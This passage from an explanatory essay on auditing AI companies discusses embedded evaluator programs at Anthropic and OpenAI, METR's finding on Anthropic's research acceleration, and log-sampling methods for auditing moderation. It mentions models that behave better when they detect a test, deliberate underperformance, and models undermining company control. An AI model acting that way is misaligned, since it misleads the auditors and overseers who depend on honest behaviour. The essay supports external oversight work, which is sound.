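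These results show what a provider could do, but they aren't evidence that one has done it. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The best-known comparable case in AI is milder. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in a public chatbot ranking, and released a different version for people to use. Meta mentioned this in its announcement and didn't have to recognize who was testing the model, but the ranking still applied to a model that the public couldn't get. There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic gives auditors better answers than it gives other users.

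Either company could easily do so before a model's release, because it grants the access itself and knows who is testing. METR had ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1, but it based its assessment mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic could therefore have misled METR through the information it provided, without using a special model.

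A model can also recognize a test without anyone at the company intending it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons testing a finished model isn't enough. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, it misleads the auditor just as a dishonest provider would, and it may mislead the provider too.

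Auditors can partly protect themselves by asking the company direct questions. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. A checklist depends on the company answering honestly, though a company takes a greater risk by giving a false written answer than by staying silent.

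### What METR found inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

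Anthropic's loss of the veto is a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms for an earlier METR review, under which Anthropic could have stopped publication. Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted that review, but readers had to trust that it would not have blocked a harsher one.

METR's first large study with deeper access, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, began on August 12, two months before the announcement. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

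This access let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. The public report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

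The public wording made the acceleration sound more safely below two than Anthropic's own analysis did. The estimate was 1.97, and a difference of 1.5 percent is meaningless in an estimate this uncertain. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The choice of words mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about this point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic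 said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. After reading METR's findings, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

Testing Claude from outside could not have revealed the difference between the two versions of the report. METR had influenced an earlier risk report in a similar way. Its review of the February report (METR, 2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public text.

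The public can check much less of this than METR could. In METR's main study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

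In a spring 2026 exercise where METR had shallower access, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI redacted almost nothing that was important to METR's conclusions, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Deeper access seems to give auditors better evidence but less freedom to publish it. Readers then have to rely on the auditor's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

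### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI could detect it.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
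- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is fairly open about the pilot's limits. It states that Transluce has editorial control, takes no payment, and will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined. But OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

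Apollo can publish what it learns from interviewing OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

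In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable, and many researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also criticized the assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

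OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is reasonable for a pilot, but the rule about unapproved employees weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company. Someone who knows the company's records are wrong is unlikely to tell an assessor if the company will hear about the conversation first.

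Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, welcomed the program because OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. In the same post, he also argues that the program breaks Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role resembles contract work.

### How far to trust an insider

The harshest criticism of METR's role came before the terms of that role were public. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

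METR has since published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties don't control its conclusions. But Anthropic could decline individual requests during the study, and it can end the arrangement. Auditors under European law, by contrast, have a right to the data, though so far only for services designated as very large, such as ChatGPT. METR's capacity is also small. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, all on one subject.

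A dishonest company could also deceive an insider by showing them incomplete records. This is harder than deceiving someone who only sends prompts, because more employees have to cooperate and the insider can check one record against another. The eleven-month classifier gap suggests that the company's own records may also be wrong without anyone having lied.

Access doesn't help auditors much if nobody knows how to measure the risk they are auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR warned that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI risk. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, similarly stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well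 as access, according to EconoTimes.

Moderation should be easier to audit. The provider's systems can record whether a reviewer read a flagged threat within a day, or whether a user received a notice. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and METR's work at Anthropic has focused on research speed and catastrophic risk. The assessors' published plans don't include tracking whether flags on users' conversations led to a ban, a police report or no action.

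An auditor could do this with a fairly small sample. Suppose a provider claims that people review every serious flag. The auditor picks 300 serious flags at random from the logs and looks for a record of each review. If all 300 have one, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of serious flags went unreviewed, because if 1 percent had, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The auditor would need only the scores, times and outcomes, so most users' messages could stay private.

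Such a sample also works even if the provider recognizes auditors, because the provider made these decisions about ordinary users before the auditor chose which decisions to examine. To hide them, it would have to falsify its records. The auditor must draw the sample personally, and should send some known violations through ordinary accounts to check that they appear in the logs.

The table shows the least access an auditor would need to reliably expose each kind of gap. Decision logs are records of scores, flags and the actions that followed, while internal records also include private reports and analyses. Auditors don't always need a model without safeguards to detect weakened answers, because public testing can be enough if the tester knows the subject and the effect is large.

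| Gap | Least access | How it exposes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The provider refuses or blocks requests under an undisclosed rule | Public testing | Matched prompts from ordinary accounts show which subjects trigger it |
| The provider promises a rule but doesn't enforce it | Public testing | Known violations have no consequences, though only logs can show why |
| The provider secretly weakens answers or switches models | A safeguards-off model | The same tasks produce better results without the safeguards |
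| The provider scores content but doesn't act on it | Decision logs | A random sample of flags shows what followed each one |
| The provider takes actions that it leaves out of its published totals | Decision logs | A count of all actions differs from the transparency report |
| The provider treats auditors better than other users | Decision logs | Randomly chosen users' records show different treatment from the auditor's |
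| The provider's public claims are more reassuring than its own analysis | Internal records | The private analysis contains estimates or doubts missing from the public version |
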